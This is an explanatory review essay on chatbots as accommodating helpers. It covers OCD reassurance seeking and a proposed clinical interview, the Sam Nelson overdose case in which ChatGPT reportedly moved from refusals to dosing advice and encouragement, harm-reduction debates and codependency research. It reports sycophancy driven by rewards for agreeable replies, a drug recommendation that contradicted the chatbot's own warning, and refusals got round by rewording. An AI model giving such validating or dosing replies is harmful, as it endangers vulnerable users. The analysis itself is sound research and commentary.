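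The people who decided to release the update are a closer comparison. They put users' immediate approval ahead of some colleagues' misgivings, much as carers of people with OCD often put immediate relief first. It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts whether commercial pressure played a part. Georgetown Law asks companies whether they have tested how sycophancy affects growth and user retention. The answers would help to show whether the helper's own needs drive the pattern in AI, as they seem to in families. Those needs may not be necessary, however. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a model becomes more sycophantic whenever agreeable replies get higher scores, even if its developer has nothing to gain.

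## People with OCD who ask chatbots for reassurance

The findings about families that apply most directly to chatbots are those on accommodating OCD. Reassurance is the most common way that relatives accommodate it, and a chatbot can give reassurance because, unlike waiting in the car while someone checks the front door, it takes only words.

### What people with OCD describe

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts from a Reddit forum about OCD. Barkhuff searched the forum for "AI" and "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance and took the first 100 that were about AI, skipping two by people under 18. In 35 posts, people described obsessions about AI, and in 31 they described compulsions that involved using it. Thirty-eight contained more general conversation, such as warnings not to ask ChatGPT for reassurance. A few posts belonged to more than one group.

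Nearly half of the obsessions were existential, such as a fear that AI will destroy the world. Some students were terrified that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of cheating with AI. In these cases AI is what the person fears, as germs might be, and nobody is accommodating the person's OCD. The compulsions are more like accommodation in families, because people asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to them, or left decisions to them.

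Many of these people called what they were doing reassurance seeking and asked other members how to stop. Like carers who keep reassuring when they know that it doesn't last, they continued despite recognising the problem. One found ChatGPT harder to resist than Google because it dealt with the specifics of each worry. Another saw an AI answer at the top of some search results without having set out to ask a chatbot anything. The answer raised a new fear, and the person then wanted reassurance about that too.

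Some posters used ChatGPT to spare their families. A 23-year-old who asked it what to study, and even what to do in old age, explained that the alternative was to keep asking their parents. Another poster suspected that friends took the end of the questions as a sign that the OCD had improved, when the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead. This may relieve parents and friends, but it could also mislead them. It could mislead researchers too. The Family Accommodation Scale measures what relatives do, so a patient who switched to a chatbot would seem to need less accommodation without being any better.

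The posts can't show how common any of this is, because everyone in the sample had written about AI, and people who use chatbots without trouble have less reason to post. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, categorised the posts alone, and nobody checked the posters' diagnoses. Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD, but the posts can't establish that. One person had become more anxious since using ChatGPT for reassurance and wondered whether it was the cause. Another insisted that it always ended the spiral. Both could be caught in the same loop, with the first noticing that the fear returns and the second noticing the relief, but the second person may also be right that it ends the spiral.

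### Relief without embarrassment

The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude, who treats people with OCD at Stanford, and Ashleigh Golden published a model in 2026 of how general-purpose chatbots can keep OCD and anxiety disorders going. Aboujaoude explained to Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* that an instant answer lets someone avoid the anxiety instead of waiting for it to pass, and the next doubt then calls for another answer. Alex and the mother were in the same loop.

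With a chatbot, there is nothing to end a bout of questions. Aboujaoude gives the example of someone who keeps asking their partner whether the stove is off. After three or four times, the partner stops answering, and the person asking feels awkward too. Asking a chatbot causes no such awkwardness. In a letter to a psychiatric journal, *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, Friars and Flynn (2025) similarly point out that chatbots lack the social cues that signal "enough is enough". They suspect that bouts of reassurance seeking that once ended by themselves may now continue.

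This can happen even when a chatbot doesn't flatter the user. One of Aboujaoude's patients, a perfectionist, used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip, looking for the best route, times and price. With chatbots, he spends ten to twelve. A colleague or a travel agent would have lost patience, but he can always ask a chatbot for a slightly better connection.

Aboujaoude thinks effects like this are much more common than the suicides and psychotic episodes journalists report, and that chatbots sometimes cause anxiety in people who had none before. The first claim is plausible, but it comes from an OCD clinic, where people who use chatbots happily are unlikely to go. The second is harder to support, since people may start asking a chatbot for reassurance because they are becoming anxious.

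*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes in more detail one patient, "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s who had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Within two years she was using it for about 90% of her work emails, asking whether a draft sounded aggressive, changing it and asking again. She uploaded messages from a new boyfriend to find out whether he was losing interest. She also asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her, and found it hard to stop even though the predictions upset her.

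Hailey went to ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or while applying to graduate schools, but could go days without it when life was calmer. She never used it to choose presents or plan birthdays, tasks for which she trusted her own judgment. This pattern suggests she used it mostly to manage doubt. But Armstrong relied on Hailey's account and clinical observation and used no standard measures, so the case can't show that ChatGPT made her less confident.

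### How a chatbot could interfere with exposure

Zaboski and colleagues have worked out the theory in the most detail. Therapeutic friction, the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that exposure therapy needs, depends in their account on five properties of the answers available to a patient:

- how quickly an answer comes
- how completely it settles the doubt
- how closely it fits the particular fear
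- how much effort it takes to get
- how many times the patient can get it before the source refuses

Friction comes from the patient's surroundings. A woman who can tolerate uncertainty and has a well-designed treatment plan might still learn little if something answers every question as soon as she has it. But more friction isn't always better, since someone who could never get an answer to anything would also be badly off.

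The researchers propose three ways AI could gradually reduce friction. The first is exaggerated certainty. For someone who craves reassurance, a chatbot's answer may act as what biologists call a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A chatbot usually answers fluently, without the hesitation you can hear when a husband, who knows only what he saw, says "I'm pretty sure you locked it."

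The second route is sycophancy. Suppose a man asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. The chatbot might agree that the worry is reasonable and go through unlikely scenarios in a soothing tone. A therapist would want him to see his prediction of disaster fail, but this reply makes the prediction seem more credible.

Telling the man that he is definitely safe relieves him too soon, while taking his fear seriously may leave him more frightened. It isn't obvious which reply is sycophantic, since the first tells him what he wants to hear and the second agrees with what he believes. A developer who trained a chatbot to stop endorsing the fear could easily make it reassure him more firmly, and a test for sycophancy might count that as an improvement.

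In the third route, digital accommodation, the patient turns to a chatbot for reassurance as they might turn to family. A husband may notice that he has answered the same question every night for a month, and then refuse to answer it again or agree to join the treatment. According to Zaboski and colleagues, a chatbot doesn't reliably recognise that its reassurance may be part of the disorder, and a therapist can't recruit it as they would a husband. They acknowledge that this varies between products. One of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another had found that a chatbot encouraged their compulsions.

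The theory fits some related disorders better than others. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others barely notice, can upload photographs and ask about them repeatedly. Someone who hoards can ask for more things to check before throwing a box away. But people who compulsively pull out their hair get relief mainly from the pulling, so a chatbot has less to contribute. Zaboski and colleagues regard this difference as a useful check on their theory. If their measure of reassurance seeking were just as high in people who pull their hair, it would probably be measuring AI use in general.

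### An interview about what the AI use is for

Clinicians who treat OCD routinely ask about family accommodation, but standard assessments contain no questions about AI. Zaboski and colleagues are developing an interview to fill this gap, the Structured Transdiagnostic Assessment of AI Relationships (STaar). It takes 20 to 30 minutes and covers five domains:

| Domain | What the clinician rates | A typical question |
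|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reliance | Using AI to express or calm feelings, or for company | What would a few days without it be like? |
| Reassurance and Checking | Using AI to settle a doubt or prevent something feared | How do you know when to stop? |
| Anthropomorphic Attribution | Believing that AI has a mind, and acting on that belief | Do you ever apologise to it? |
| Epistemic Trust | Treating what AI says as true, even against other sources | Would you believe it over your doctor? |
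| Displacement | Giving up people, skills, activities or care for AI | Do you go to people less because of it? |

Each domain has four items, which the clinician scores from 0 to 4 and averages. The clinician records how many hours the patient spends with AI but doesn't score them, so a programmer who uses a chatbot all day and has given up nothing would score zero for Displacement. Saying "please" to a chatbot doesn't count as believing it has a mind, but apologising to repair the harm of an insult does. The researchers expect most patients to score low in every domain, including some who use AI a lot.

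In the interview, the clinician separately rates what AI has made possible for the patient, how much it interferes with daily life, and whether the patient hides using it. The clinician must also ask about conversations that involved suicide or harm. Unwanted thoughts of harm are a common obsession and can horrify the person who has them, so the clinician rates them separately from suicidal thoughts.

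STaar is still a draft. Nobody yet knows whether two clinicians would give the same patient similar scores, or whether the five domains are distinct. A patient who talks to a chatbot for comfort instead of to a friend would probably score on both Emotional Reliance and Displacement. The researchers say such pairs of domains should be merged if they don't separate in the validation study.

### Telling practice from reassurance

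A chatbot can respond as many times as a person asks, which makes it a source of endless reassurance but could also make it useful for treatment. A patient might use one to come up with exposures or to rehearse what to do when an urge comes. Zaboski and colleagues suggest four questions for telling these uses from reassurance. The first and most important is how the person knows when to stop.

Suppose a man who fears contamination asks a chatbot to help him plan ten exposures, from touching his own shoe to using a public toilet. The planning is a task if he stops once he has ten, but it has become another compulsion if he keeps revising the list until it feels "just right".

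The second question is whether the chatbot's answer leaves him uncertain. Being told where he could practise leaves him unsure whether he will fall ill, but being told that the toilet seat is safe removes the doubt that the exposure was supposed to raise. The third is whether he is learning to manage without the chatbot, since by the end of treatment he should be able to plan an exposure on his own. The fourth is whether he is carrying out the plan he made with his therapist or asking the chatbot if the plan is a good idea.

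Nobody has tested whether these questions work. The first may flag too many people, since many writers without OCD also stop editing an email when it feels right. A clinician would probably also have to ask whether sending it before then causes mild annoyance, which is ordinary, or an evening of dread.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help plan exposure therapy. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, asked GPT-5 to write graded lists of ten exposures for 72 invented patients, and asked specialists to write lists for 18 of them. Three other specialists rated all the lists without knowing that any came from AI. GPT-5's average ratings ranged from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5, and the human lists scored significantly higher only for covering the range of difficulty. When the raters later saw matched pairs, none could identify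 the AI list more often than chance. In the team's earlier study of OCD, which used GPT-4, experts rated the AI lists as acceptable and about as safe as human ones, but less appropriate, specific and useful.

Both GPT-5's lists and the specialists' lists were rated less safe for patients who were completely convinced that their flaw was real. No patient carried out any of the rated plans. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, warns that AI can't tell whether someone is performing a mental compulsion during an exposure, using the exposure as self-punishment, or just enduring it until it ends. A therapist in the room may also miss these things, but can watch the patient and ask about them.

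AI may also help to identify OCD. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT 4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all now superseded, recognised OCD in written case descriptions more accurately than mental health professionals did. This is encouraging because many people with OCD go undiagnosed for years. But a case description sets out the symptoms, while a user may ask only whether undercooked chicken is dangerous. To recognise the question as a compulsion, a chatbot would need evidence that the user keeps asking it.

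*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years, suggests that people can sometimes learn from a chatbot's answers. The writer recalls moving from searching for serious illnesses to recognising familiar symptoms more calmly. At other times, an answer reassured the writer but left them wanting to check again. The paper proposes that designers aim for "Closure", meaning that a chatbot should help someone stop checking their body or asking for reassurance. Researchers would have to look at later episodes to know whether this had worked, since someone who ends a conversation may have stopped only to take their pulse.

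People with OCD seem open to limited help of this kind. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 24 adults in 2024. Many would accept AI for tasks such as tracking symptoms if a clinician stayed in charge. They worried about errors and privacy, and thought AI couldn't replace a clinician's empathy or reassurance. In a separate analysis of the same participants' use of digital technology, Occhino-Moede et al. (2026) found that compulsive checking and reassurance seeking were very common.

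### Changing how patients use chatbots

Zaboski and colleagues suggest adapting what therapists already do for OCD. The patient first learns how a chatbot can fit into the reassurance cycle, then records what prompted each use, what they asked and how they felt afterwards. This record, a form of functional assessment, may show the patient that ten questions brought less relief than the first. The patient also practises delaying a question and testing beliefs such as "I must be completely certain before I decide".

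The patient then cuts back in steps. At first they may ask once, without follow-up questions or rewording. Later they make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, then without consulting it, and eventually do the same with more important decisions. After each step they review whether what they feared came true. The therapist has to watch for the patient taking their questions elsewhere, to a search engine, a forum, or the parents who had been spared them while the patient used the chatbot.

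The treatment plan should leave useful habits alone. A patient may compulsively use a chatbot to check for cancer symptoms and also depend on it to start writing emails. Treatment that stops the checking but leaves the patient unable to write an email has created a new problem.

Patients can also change the chatbot's instructions, for example by telling it that they have OCD and asking it to decline repeated requests for reassurance. Aboujaoude similarly suggests instructions that limit certain topics or remind the user to take a break. This would make the chatbot a little more like a relative who has joined the treatment, but much less dependable, because it may not follow the instructions and a frightened patient can open a new session without them in seconds. Some settings may be available only to paying customers, and a diagnosis typed into a commercial product may not stay private.

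Checking the settings can also become a compulsion. A patient might ask a forbidden question to see whether the chatbot still refuses, then adjust the wording and test it again. Similarly, Hailey knew that chatbots tend to be agreeable, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers, then kept asking whether it was just saying what she wanted to hear. When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she found the answer more believable, but she still went on asking. Partly for this reason, Zaboski and colleagues put the graded steps first and treat the settings as an extra.

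They haven't tested any of these methods for AI use, and present them as ideas for clinical trials. The graded steps have the most support because they closely resemble response prevention, which works for other compulsions. These steps also depend on the patient changing, so a chatbot update is less likely to undo them.

Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline questions a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. These limits would inconvenience people who repeat a question because they didn't understand the answer, and a sudden refusal could be very distressing for someone in the middle of a compulsion. Developers may find a better model in Philpot and colleagues' advice to relatives, which is to offer support instead of certainty. A chatbot could acknowledge the fear, point out that the question has come up several times and ask what the person and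 their therapist agreed to do.

### What would test the theory

No study has yet shown that reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure therapy, so Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on the similarity between reassurance from a chatbot and reassurance from a relative. Researchers still disagree about how harmful reassurance from relatives is.

Users' opinions won't settle whether a chatbot is helping them. Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* cites a survey in which 13% of young Americans had used generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those had found it helpful. Someone caught in a reassurance loop would probably call it helpful too, because each answer does help for a while.

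Zaboski and colleagues draw six testable predictions from their framework. Besides the trial that limits AI reassurance and the comparison of function with amount of use, they propose four studies. One would follow people through their day and compare how soon the urge to ask again returns after reassurance from a chatbot and after reassurance from a person, matching the two for worry and level of distress. They expect the urge to return sooner after the chatbot. The prediction would fail if the urge took as long or longer to return.

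Another study would use a single source and vary whether its answers are hedged or certain, general or tailored, immediate or delayed, and limited or unlimited in number. If the theory is right, these properties should matter, but whether the answer came from a machine should not. This study would be the most useful to developers because they could adjust each property separately.

A third study would put a reply in the middle of an exposure. A girl who feared contamination from a door handle would predict how likely she was to fall ill, touch the handle, and then read a reply that either validated her fear or was non-committal. Zaboski and colleagues expect her to learn less if the reply validates her fear. Adding a group who read that the handle was clean would test plain reassurance, which some of Barkhuff's posters asked chatbots for.

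The last study would follow patients through exposure therapy and record their AI use every week. A patient could do all the homework and still undo its benefit by asking a chatbot for reassurance after each exercise, and currently neither the therapist nor a trial researcher would know. The prediction would fail if, among patients who followed the treatment equally well, AI use was unrelated to progress.

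The first results may come from simpler studies. In December 2025 the University of Chicago cleared a pilot survey of chatbot use in OCD, according to *Notification of Exempt Determination* (2025). In *OCD, Suicide, AI*, Smith invites people to join a study of whether seeking reassurance from AI is associated with more severe OCD. It probably is, since people with worse OCD have more doubts to ask about, but that association wouldn't show that the reassurance makes OCD worse. Researchers had the same problem with family accommodation. Chatbots offer a better way around it, because researchers can easily assign patients at random to a chatbot that hesitates to reassure them, which they can't do with family members.

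## Sam Nelson's drug use and the dispute over harm reduction

Evidence about conversations in which chatbots encourage drug use comes mostly from individual cases, because it would be unethical to randomly assign people to such a chatbot. Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, asked ChatGPT about drugs for roughly 18 months. He died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19.

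Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, read his conversations and shared some of them with the news site SFGATE, which reported the case in January 2026. In May 2026 she and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI. The logs are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but no court has yet tested the lawsuit's claims about why it wrote those things and how they affected Nelson.

### What the logs show

Nelson first asked ChatGPT about drugs in November 2023, when he was 18, according to Futurism's *Trip Sitter*. He wanted to know how much of a herbal drug would give a strong high, and explained that he didn't want to overdose and could find little information online. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* reports that ChatGPT refused to help and suggested that he speak to a health care professional.

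Nelson kept using ChatGPT for homework, computer problems and conversations about anxiety and depression, and kept asking it about drugs. Filter, a magazine that covers drug policy, describes refusals that gradually gave way over the months to dosing advice, recovery tips and outright encouragement. The change may have been less steady. *Incident 1370* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reports his mother's claim that ChatGPT sometimes gave detailed instructions after first refusing.

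News reports also differ on details. Filter places the line "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" above its account of ChatGPT's changing replies, but WHMI, a radio station, attributes it to Nelson. If Nelson wrote it, ChatGPT was going along with his plan rather than encouraging him unprompted. In WHMI's version, ChatGPT then told him to take more.

The OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says Nelson manipulated ChatGPT into answering. That may be unfair to him, since according to the lawsuit he often asked whether something was safe or whether he would be OK if he took it, as any worried person might. Getting past a refusal also took little skill. PBS describes researchers who did it by telling ChatGPT the information was for a presentation or a friend.

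Nelson had sought help before he died. Hoodline's *San Jose Mom Says ChatGPT Egged On Drug Binge* (2026) reports that his mother found him unresponsive in his bedroom the day after he visited a clinic. In CBS News's *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, she said she knew he used ChatGPT for homework but not that he was asking it about drugs. She therefore couldn't have told the clinic about those conversations.

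### What the lawsuit alleges

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the 57-page complaint in detail. A screenshot from 9 April 2024 shows ChatGPT still refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, and the parents say the new model followed different rules, which required it to inform people without trying to change their minds and to avoid sounding judgmental. By December 2024, ChatGPT was giving Nelson the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another.

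The parents also blame ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for later conversations. In June 2024 it recorded that Nelson had a substance use disorder, described in one note as "severe", and later that month it recorded his interest in drugs. The parents allege that ChatGPT used these notes to personalise its advice when it should have referred him to treatment. They also say it could process only a limited amount of earlier conversation, so it could no longer access its old warnings. If so, ChatGPT had a record of his interest in drugs but not of its own warnings, whereas a relative would probably remember both.

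Nelson's monthly messages to ChatGPT rose from a few dozen in early 2023 to about 1,400 before his death, though not all of them were about drugs. This seems to fit the prediction that accommodation grows as a relationship lengthens, but the model also changed over this period, ChatGPT gained notes about him, and he may have learned which wording worked. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by putting his questions to the old and new models, with and without the notes. Gizmodo mentions the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but that update lasted only days and can't explain advice from December 2024.

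The most serious allegation concerns Nelson's last conversation, in the early hours of 31 May. He had taken one drug, felt sick and asked whether another would help. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT had warned earlier in the conversation that mixing certain drugs is "how people stop breathing". It still recommended the second drug and gave a dose. As he described worsening symptoms, it offered further suggestions in case the nausea continued but didn't tell him to get medical help. A toxicology report later found a fatal combination of alcohol and the two drugs.

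Matthew Bergman, one of the parents' lawyers, says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT didn't give even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal. This appears to contradict the complaint, which describes a warning. The warning doesn't excuse the advice, and it may have made things worse if Nelson assumed that ChatGPT had accounted for the danger when it chose the dose.

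OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told CBS News that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that clinicians are helping to improve its safeguards. It said these safeguards are designed to recognise distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help. Its statement didn't address whether the advice contributed to his death.

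Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the parents, lists the case as active in San Francisco Superior Court. In February 2026, before Nelson's parents filed, a judge ordered that several other suits over GPT-4o be coordinated there. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the group's earlier cases have joined that proceeding but does not say whether this one has. No ruling on the parents' claims had been reported by early December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

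### Which kinds of enabling fit

Advice on how to take drugs is the clearest match to enabling, because it facilitates drug use. But ChatGPT didn't buy drugs for Nelson or take them with him, and those are the behaviours with the best evidence of harm in couples. Nobody has measured how much difference it makes when a partner only explains how to take drugs.

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT normalised Nelson's drug use. The complaint, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*, calls ChatGPT a "validator of harmful behaviors" and describes emoji-filled recommendations that made getting high into a game. This goes beyond what the enabling scale calls minimisation. But at other times ChatGPT told Nelson that he had taken too much or that something was dangerous, which is the opposite of minimising.

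Softening the consequences fits this case least well. ChatGPT offered tips for recovery and ways to ease withdrawal, much as a relative might help someone through a hangover. But doctors ease withdrawal too, and ChatGPT isn't known to have helped Nelson hide his drug use from his parents or his university. In May 2025 it gave him a plan for lowering his tolerance to a drug. The plan might have supported his recovery if he wanted to quit, but it supported the habit if he wanted the drug to feel strong again. Because the wording would be the same in either case, a functional assessment would have to establish how he used the plan.

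None of these categories fits the last night very well. Enabling describes how a habit continues over months, while the final replies, as reported, were bad medical advice about an emergency. A cold, disapproving chatbot could have given the same advice, so making ChatGPT less sycophantic might not have prevented it.

### The case for answering

The parents want the court to make OpenAI build in fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs. People who work in harm reduction, which tries to make risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring anyone to stop first, would object that ChatGPT did refuse Nelson at first. He had asked partly because he was afraid of overdosing, and he still had no answer when the conversation ended. People in his position can instead ask friends or strangers on a forum, who may know nothing about pharmacology. They may avoid doctors because they fear a lecture,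 a medical record or the police.

Opponents of needle exchanges argued that they facilitated drug use, the same objection that people now raise against chatbots. At an exchange, someone who injects drugs trades used syringes for sterile ones, so they have less reason to share needles, which can spread HIV. By the usual definition, this is enabling, because it makes injecting easier and one of its worst consequences less likely.

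Critics feared that syringe exchanges would encourage injecting, but decades of research have found that they reduce disease without leading more people to use drugs or making users take them more often. In New York City, Don Des Jarlais and colleagues found that new HIV infections among people who injected drugs fell between 1990 and 2002, as syringe exchange and other prevention services expanded. The trend in one city can't show how much the exchanges contributed.

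Other measures have a similar history. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and laws that make it easier to get are associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths. Test strips can detect fentanyl, a very strong opioid. Most American states still classed these strips as drug paraphernalia in 2021, but at least 46 had legalised them by August 2024.

Harm reduction undermines any argument that help is bad simply because it makes drug use safer or easier. It fits better with CRAFT's definition of enabling, because a clean needle that protects someone from HIV without changing how often they inject doesn't reinforce the habit.

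The evidence for harm reduction doesn't extend very far to chatbots. A sterile needle works whether or not the person tells the truth, and staff at a needle exchange can see that someone is ill and help them get treatment. A chatbot's advice may be wrong, and it can change from one day to the next. No published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go after a refusal, or whether they come to more harm than people who get a careful answer. It is plausible that refusals make people less safe, but neither that claim nor the claim that answers make people less safe has been tested so far.

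### Duties borrowed from pharmacists

A recent legal proposal would avoid both blanket refusal and unrestricted advice by giving AI companies duties like those of pharmacists. American courts once tended to treat pharmacists as people who simply handed over what a doctor had ordered. They now expect more, and the proposal applies several of their rulings to chatbots:

| Case | What the court required of pharmacists | What a chatbot would have to do |
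|---|---|---|
| *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (Illinois, 2002) | Warn the patient or doctor when the pharmacy's own records show that a drug is dangerous for that patient | Use what the person has already disclosed to warn them |
| *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994) | Stop refilling a dangerous prescription when the patient is getting through it unreasonably fast | Notice when someone's drug use is escalating |
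| *Cottam v. CVS* (Massachusetts, 2002) | Give complete information after taking on the job of warning about side effects | Avoid partial warnings that make a risk look manageable |

Under these proposed rules, ChatGPT would have refused to recommend a second drug to Nelson. It would have warned him that his nausea might itself be a sign of danger, told him how to reach poison control, and said that it couldn't assess his condition. It could still have discussed drug risks with him on other days, without requiring him to quit. Chatbots could also explain how to recognise an overdose, but could not help anyone buy or make illegal drugs.

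Unlike a chatbot, a pharmacist has a licence, a prescription and a bottle whose contents are known. Someone who buys pills from a stranger may not know what is in them, so even accurate information about the drug they think they have could mislead them.

The proposal also asks companies to keep as little data as possible, because people may not ask for help if they expect the company to store their questions. But this makes it harder to fulfill the duty to notice escalation. Nelson's drug use developed over 18 months, and a chatbot with no record of past conversations could not have compared his newer questions with his earlier ones. A company could let users choose to keep a short safety record, but those at most risk might be the least willing to keep one.

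### Telling information from encouragement

A developer needs to tell safety information from encouragement before anyone knows how a conversation will end. One way is to imagine that the user hasn't decided whether to take the drug. Praise for the plan or tips for a stronger effect might make that person more eager to try it, but a description of the signs of an overdose, with advice to call an ambulance if they appear, shouldn't.

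The developer can also consider whether an answer would still be safe if the user had lied or left something out. The signs of an overdose are the same for a student preparing a presentation and for someone who has just swallowed a pill. But a personal dose is safe only if the user has described their health, and everything else they have taken, accurately and in full. This test makes rewording a request less of a problem, since safety information does no harm if the user invented the presentation.

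Suppose a man who has drunk a bottle of vodka every day for years tells a chatbot that he stopped last night. He is shaking and proud of himself. A sycophantic reply would congratulate him and urge him to keep going. That could kill him, because sudden withdrawal from heavy drinking can cause seizures. A safer reply would tell him that the shaking is a warning sign, that he needs medical help today, and that people who drink this much shouldn't stop suddenly without it.

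The safer reply is clearly safety information, but it fails the first test because it might make him more likely to drink. It passes the second because it is sound advice for anyone who drinks that heavily, whatever their reason for asking. The first test therefore needs an exception for warnings about the danger of stopping. If he then asks how much to drink to stay safe until he sees a doctor, the chatbot should leave that to a clinician or an emergency line, because the answer depends on facts it can't check.

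Some people will never call a clinician, and a chatbot that won't suggest a dose leaves them to guess. Harm-reduction workers might reasonably prefer a cautious figure to a guess. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what people do after each kind of reply. Until they have, there is more reason to trust chatbots with general warnings than with advice on individual doses.

### What one death can show

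Nelson's case alone is enough to show that a widely used chatbot could store a note about someone's drug problem and still advise him on taking drugs. It also gives developers a specific failure to test for, in which a model warns a user and then gives advice that contradicts the warning.

The case for a causal link is strongest for the last night. ChatGPT recommended a drug, and Nelson died within hours with that drug in his blood. But he had asked about it by name, so he may already have had it and might have taken it anyway. He had also been drinking. A better reply might have saved him, or he might have ignored it.

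It is much harder to say whether ChatGPT prolonged or deepened his drug use over the previous 18 months. His first question about drugs was about getting high, so his interest didn't begin with ChatGPT's encouragement. Using more drugs would have given him more to ask about, and the replies may also have made him more willing to try things. Psychiatrists who study chat logs from people with psychosis face the same difficulty. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, one suggests that the chatbot may have hastened or worsened illness in some patients who would have become ill anyway.

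A single death also can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good among everyone who asks them about drugs. Someone who read a chatbot's warning and decided not to take the pills would have no reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer. To count such people, researchers would need a representative sample of conversations and a way to find out what happened afterwards. But the court can find OpenAI liable for Nelson's death without deciding whether ChatGPT made other drug users safer.

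## Codependency and companion apps that say they need the user

Codependency concerns why a helper keeps helping, which is a separate question from the dispute over Sam Nelson's death and what ChatGPT told him. In the popular account, a codependent wife looks after a drinker partly because she needs to be needed, so she would lose something if he recovered. Some AI companions tell their users that they need them, though nobody has shown that a chatbot needs anything.

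### From a support group to a proposed diagnosis

The idea of codependency grew out of groups for drinkers' relatives. Al-Anon, founded in 1951, regards alcoholism as a family illness, which implies that the drinker's wife has something to recover from too. The word "codependent" probably developed in Minnesota in the late 1970s from an earlier term, "co-alcoholic".

In the 1980s the idea spread far beyond treatment centres. Melody Beattie, who had been treated for drug addiction, wrote the best-known popular book on it, *Codependent No More* (1986). That October, 30 people in Phoenix held the first meeting of Co-Dependents Anonymous (CoDA), a twelve-step programme for people who want healthier relationships. By the end of December it had 120 groups.

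Also in 1986, the psychiatrist Timmen Cermak proposed making codependency an official diagnosis, as a personality disorder. A personality disorder is a lasting pattern of thinking, feeling and relating to others that causes distress or interferes with daily life. The proposal failed, but *Co‐Dependency Revisited* (Molina, Taiwo and Grey, 2026), a review of 30 studies published since 2013, traces the habit of treating codependency as a fault in the individual partly to Cermak. Some psychoanalytic writers were harsher, calling codependent people "volunteer-victims" and their condition more damaging than alcoholism.

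*The Burnout Concept as a Theoretical Framework for Investigating the Caregiving Impact* links this view to the 1950s theories that blamed alcoholics' wives, and notes that the usual remedy was to break off the codependent relationship. CRAFT does nearly the opposite, since it relies on the relationship to change the drinking.

### What the scales measure

The Spann–Fischer Codependency Scale has 16 statements, each rated from 1 to 6. Researchers reverse the scoring of two items and add up the answers, so totals run from 16 to 96. Lynda Spann and Judith Fischer, who designed the scale, defined codependency as an extreme focus on other people, a failure to express feelings, and a habit of finding personal meaning in relationships. Suppose a nurse plans every weekend around her sister, never admits to being annoyed, and feels worthless when nobody asks for her help. She fits this description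 even if nobody in her family drinks, because the definition doesn't mention addiction.

A Norwegian team tested a scale on 664 people and described codependency as a mixture of self-sacrifice, suppressed emotion and attempts to control others. Spann and Fischer's definition does not include control.

### Is it a condition at all?

The most basic problem is that researchers define codependency inconsistently. In the studies that Molina and colleagues reviewed, it is variously treated as a personality trait, a behavioural addiction, an emotional disorder, a reaction to childhood trauma and a stigmatising label. Two studies of "codependent women" may therefore be about quite different people.

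Codependency also overlaps with better established problems. In a Hungarian study of 407 adults, only 16% of those classed as codependent had neither borderline nor dependent personality traits. The researchers took this as a sign that codependency can exist separately, but it could equally mean that for most people the label adds little to what a clinician already knows. Researchers also disagree about whether low self-esteem is part of the definition of codependency or a consequence of it. A codependency questionnaire that includes questions about self-worth will naturally give higher scores to people with low self-esteem.

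Recent evidence only partly supports another claim by critics, that codependency has little to do with living with an addict. Wives of alcoholics scored higher on codependency than other women in a Turkish study, and relatives of people with addictions scored higher than a comparison group in the Norwegian one. But codependency also seems to be common among parents of children with intellectual disabilities, and scores are higher in people who were neglected or abused as children. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Codependency Among Wives of Alcohol Users* also links codependency to depression, unhappy marriages and weak social support. All three could result from years with a heavy drinker, which is how Joan Jackson explained wives' distress in 1954.

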